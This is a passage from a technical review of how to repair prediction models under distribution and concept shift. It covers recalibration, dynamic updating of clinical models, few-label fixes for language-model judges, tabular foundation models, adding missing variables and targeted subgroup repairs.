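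In the brain-injury sample, 34% of patients died, compared with 24% in the original data, yet the intercept was almost exactly zero because the patients' features accounted for the higher mortality. Some effects had changed in strength, particularly those of age and of pupils that no longer reacted to light. The fever model's intercept and slope were both nearly perfect, but the procedure still selected a full revision (p = 0.001), so checking only those two measures would have missed the change. The coefficient for a fast heartbeat rose from −0.05 to 0.48, and the one for looking ill fell from 0.32 to 0.07. However, the revision raised the model's ranking score, equivalent to AUROC, only from 0.76 to 0.77.

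The procedure can be too cautious when a model has few predictors. In the two-hospital example, by the usual large-sample approximation, a full revision predicts better on average than Platt scaling once there are about 50 labelled patients, but the hospital would need about 400 for an 80% chance of selecting that revision. Requiring significance at the 5% level helps prevent needless changes but also means missing some useful ones. Vergouwe and colleagues found much smaller coefficient errors with their procedure than with routine revision, but in their simulation nothing had changed, so leaving the model alone was the right answer.

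There is also no step between changing the slope and re-estimating every coefficient. A sparse correction such as SGShift would fit there, and would suit a model in which two of fifty predictors have changed their effect.

Hospitals may have to repeat the choice as new outcomes arrive. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel applied the procedure to survival after lung transplants from 2010 to 2015. In 24 quarterly reviews, the procedure left the model unchanged 12 times, changed only the intercept three times, changed the intercept and slope four times, and refitted the model five times. The best remedy, or at least the evidence for it, apparently varied from quarter to quarter. Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024) set out steps for making such updates routine in *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides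 a systematic process*, using a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis.

### Repairs with a few target labels

The study of language-model judges is the clearest test of recalibration with very few labels. Afrin and Shihab fitted maps on 16 labelled answers from the target task and counted how often each map worsened the judge's Brier score. Using target labels instead of labels from another task lowered that rate from 34% to 12% of transfers for Platt scaling. For temperature scaling, the rate fell only from 13% to 9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

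There is also less evidence than the number of transfers suggests. A map fitted on the target's labels is the same whichever task served as the source, so the 448 transfers contain only 64 distinct combinations of judge and target. The 9% corresponds to six of these combinations. The result still held on answers from a second model, where temperature scaling on target labels did harm in 5% of transfers. Platt scaling on 16 target labels also helped better judges, lowering the mean Brier score of the four stronger open models from 0.299 to 0.181 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.232 to 0.180. Platt scaling fitted on another task had made both scores worse.

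These repairs were substantial, and none of them involved naming a feature, but they were probably incomplete. For the eight original judges, temperature scaling on target labels reduced the average calibration error from 0.393 to 0.254. Each estimate came from 24 answers in four groups, so even a perfectly calibrated judge could show an error of up to about 0.16 by chance, but chance alone can't explain an error of 0.254.

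A better Brier score also may not lead to better decisions. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below that threshold, so the rule accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the expected loss from its decisions rose. Anyone who recalibrates a model should therefore check the thresholds applied to its scores.

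For tabular data, Zeng and colleagues used a few target labels to adapt the model itself. They wrote each row of census data as text ("The [feature name] is [value]"), used a language model to turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for some missing variables. They then trained the network further on 32 labelled people from the target state and used another 32 to choose its settings.

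Across 7,650 pairs of states and outcomes, the extra training helped most where concept shift was strongest. For predicting public health insurance, it raised the F1 score by 1.2 percentage points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the most concept shift. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found; here it is averaged over both labels.) In those 500 pairs, the adapted network beat boosted trees trained on the source by 2.2 points. For income, the extra training improved only marginally on using all 64 labels to choose settings. Updating the network at all mattered more than the method of updating.

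This result is limited evidence about repairing calibration, for two reasons. F1 depends only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Also, the 32 cases used to choose settings were half positive and half negative, and finding such a balanced set can require labeling many more than 32 people. In Puerto Rico, where 11% of people earn over $50,000, an analyst would have to label about 145 randomly chosen people to find 16 who do.

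More recent work uses tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables that takes labelled rows as input and predicts the labels of new rows without separate training. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts TabPFN to improve its predictions for the group on which it performs worst. In transfers among three domains, the better of two versions raised the average worst-group score from 64.2 to 76.9 and the overall score from 78.2 to 79.2. Another approach pretrains the network on synthetic data whose causal relationships change over time, so that it needs no adaptation later. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) objects that no single pretraining can prepare a model for every covariate shift, and that users can't check beforehand whether the pretraining covers their shift. The objection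 is even stronger for concept shift, which unlabelled data may not reveal.

Robust training has the same appeal, because it is meant to protect a model without labels or diagnosis. It usually minimises the worst loss over a range of hypothetical distributions near the source. Wang and colleagues found that such methods did no better than ordinary training on their 172 pairs of real domains. But in the earlier version of that study, choosing a model's settings on a small target sample substantially improved both robust methods and tree ensembles.

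### Labels from an affected region

If an analyst can collect only a few more labels, a diagnosis can show where to collect them. Liu and colleagues tested this on the move of their income model from California to Puerto Rico. They added labels for either 250 Puerto Ricans chosen at random or 250 from the group of college-educated workers that their tree had identified. They tested five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees, and report that labels from the identified group improved accuracy more. They show the accuracies only in a chart and describe the results as preliminary.

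The two hospitals illustrate why. Of 250 patients chosen at random, about 125 are referred, and only those provide information about the change. If all 250 are referred patients, the standard error of the correction for referral falls from about 0.20 to 0.14.

However, the comparison doesn't count the labelled target cases needed to find the region. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 such cases from the new settings, and an analyst with that many labels could train on all of them instead of collecting 250 more. The method would be more convincing if it found a useful region with a few hundred labels, or if a region found in one state helped analysts choose which cases to label in the next.

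Regional labels can also make predictions worse if the analyst uses them for the wrong remedy. An intercept correction fitted only to referred patients would be −1.5. Applying it to everyone would lower the prediction for an unreferred patient without a chronic illness from the correct 0.119 to 0.029.

### Recording a missing variable

Liu and colleagues also used this region to find a second remedy. They noticed that many of the jobs in it require good communication and that most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so they added English proficiency from the census survey to the features. The drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. (The accuracies printed in their charts imply 9.6 and 1.8.) The new feature improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 kinds of model they tried, but it brought no significant improvement in South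 Dakota.

This is the largest improvement in any of the tests, but the tree pointed only to education and occupation, and the researchers had to think of language themselves. The result also does not prove that language barriers caused the shift. If Californians who speak little English tend to earn less, a model given this variable will predict lower incomes for most Puerto Ricans, whatever the reason incomes are lower there. That may be good enough for prediction, but a policy of teaching English to raise incomes would need other evidence.

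Liu and colleagues were fortunate that the survey had recorded English proficiency in both places. A hospital that starts to record referrals today has no referral data for its old patients, so it must estimate the new coefficient from a small recent sample. In *Improving prediction models with new markers*, Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (2016) found that re-estimating all the coefficients along with the new one led to overfitting. Changing only a few coefficients, or shrinking them, limited the overfitting. Combining the old and new data and filling in the missing values statistically worked well in every scenario they studied. Under concept shift, this approach needs some care because it could blend two relationships that differ.

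### Repairing a pipeline or part of a model

After SHIFT led Singh and colleagues to the mismatched counts of emergency-department visits, they corrected the data extraction, which did not require a new model. The test for subgroup harm from covariate shift was then no longer significant. This does not prove that the problem was gone, and they don't report whether the concept shift disappeared too.

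The other test compared three ways to repair the public health insurance model after its move from Nebraska to Louisiana. The first retrained the model for everyone on all the variables. The second retrained it using only the employment variables that a rival method, TE-VIM, had selected. The third, the targeted repair, updated the model only for the subgroup SHIFT had found, and only with respect to demographic variables.

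| Model | AUC, everyone | AUC, subgroup that the old model served badly | AUC, subgroup that full retraining harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Full retraining | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Employment variables only | 73.0 | 64.9 | – |
| Targeted update | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted update does only slightly better overall than full retraining, and the 95% intervals overlap (72.8 to 76.8 and 71.0 to 75.0). The difference in the last column is larger but less reliable. Its intervals are wide (24.6 to 59.2 and 46.8 to 83.6), which suggests that the subgroup contains only dozens of people. Singh and colleagues also chose this subgroup because the fully retrained model did badly there, so part of its poor score may be due to chance, and almost any other model would look better on the same people. A fair comparison would choose the subgroup using one set of people and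 measure both models on another. Because AUC depends only on ranking, the test also doesn't show which updated model gives better probabilities.

### The case against diagnosis, and the reply

If the only goal is good probabilities, finding the shifted features may be unnecessary. In the two-hospital example, isotonic regression removed 98% of the avoidable loss, and sixteen labels were enough to improve most of the language-model judges. Methods that identify features or regions also need labels, often enough to train a replacement model. The Louisiana sample had 12,000 people, while the original model was trained on only 3,166 from Nebraska. Lyu and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance in their real data with sparse corrections, but a recalibrated or retrained model might have done at least as well with the same labels. None of these tests compares the calibration of a feature-based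 correction with that of simple recalibration on the same real target cases.

When labels are plentiful, prompt and trustworthy, the argument is mostly right. Retraining may be the easiest remedy, and a diagnosis may never be worth the effort. The argument is weaker when labels are scarce, because knowing the shifted feature leaves fewer parameters to estimate. If the second hospital's staff already know that its discharge arrangements for referred patients are different, they can fit the correction for referral with one parameter, the same number as a new intercept. That knowledge comes from outside the data, and they would lose much of the advantage if they had to search fifty features for the right one.

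A diagnosis has three other uses, even when labels are plentiful. The most practical is finding faults. A model retrained on wrongly extracted visit counts would fit the error, and its predictions would go wrong again when someone fixed the extraction. Retraining on new labels would cause a similar problem if the model's own predictions had prompted treatment that lowered the risk.

A single recalibration map can leave predictions too high in some groups and too low in others, which can harm those groups. A list of candidate features also helps an analyst choose which groups to check separately, even if some of the features are wrong.

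Finally, researchers may want to understand the change itself, as in the COVID-19 and lupus studies by Lyu and colleagues. Recalibration might improve the predictions in both cases, but it would not explain anything about the disease. Identifying the wrong feature is also more harmful here, because it can lead a laboratory to study the wrong gene. In a predictive model, a close substitute for the right feature may work nearly as well.
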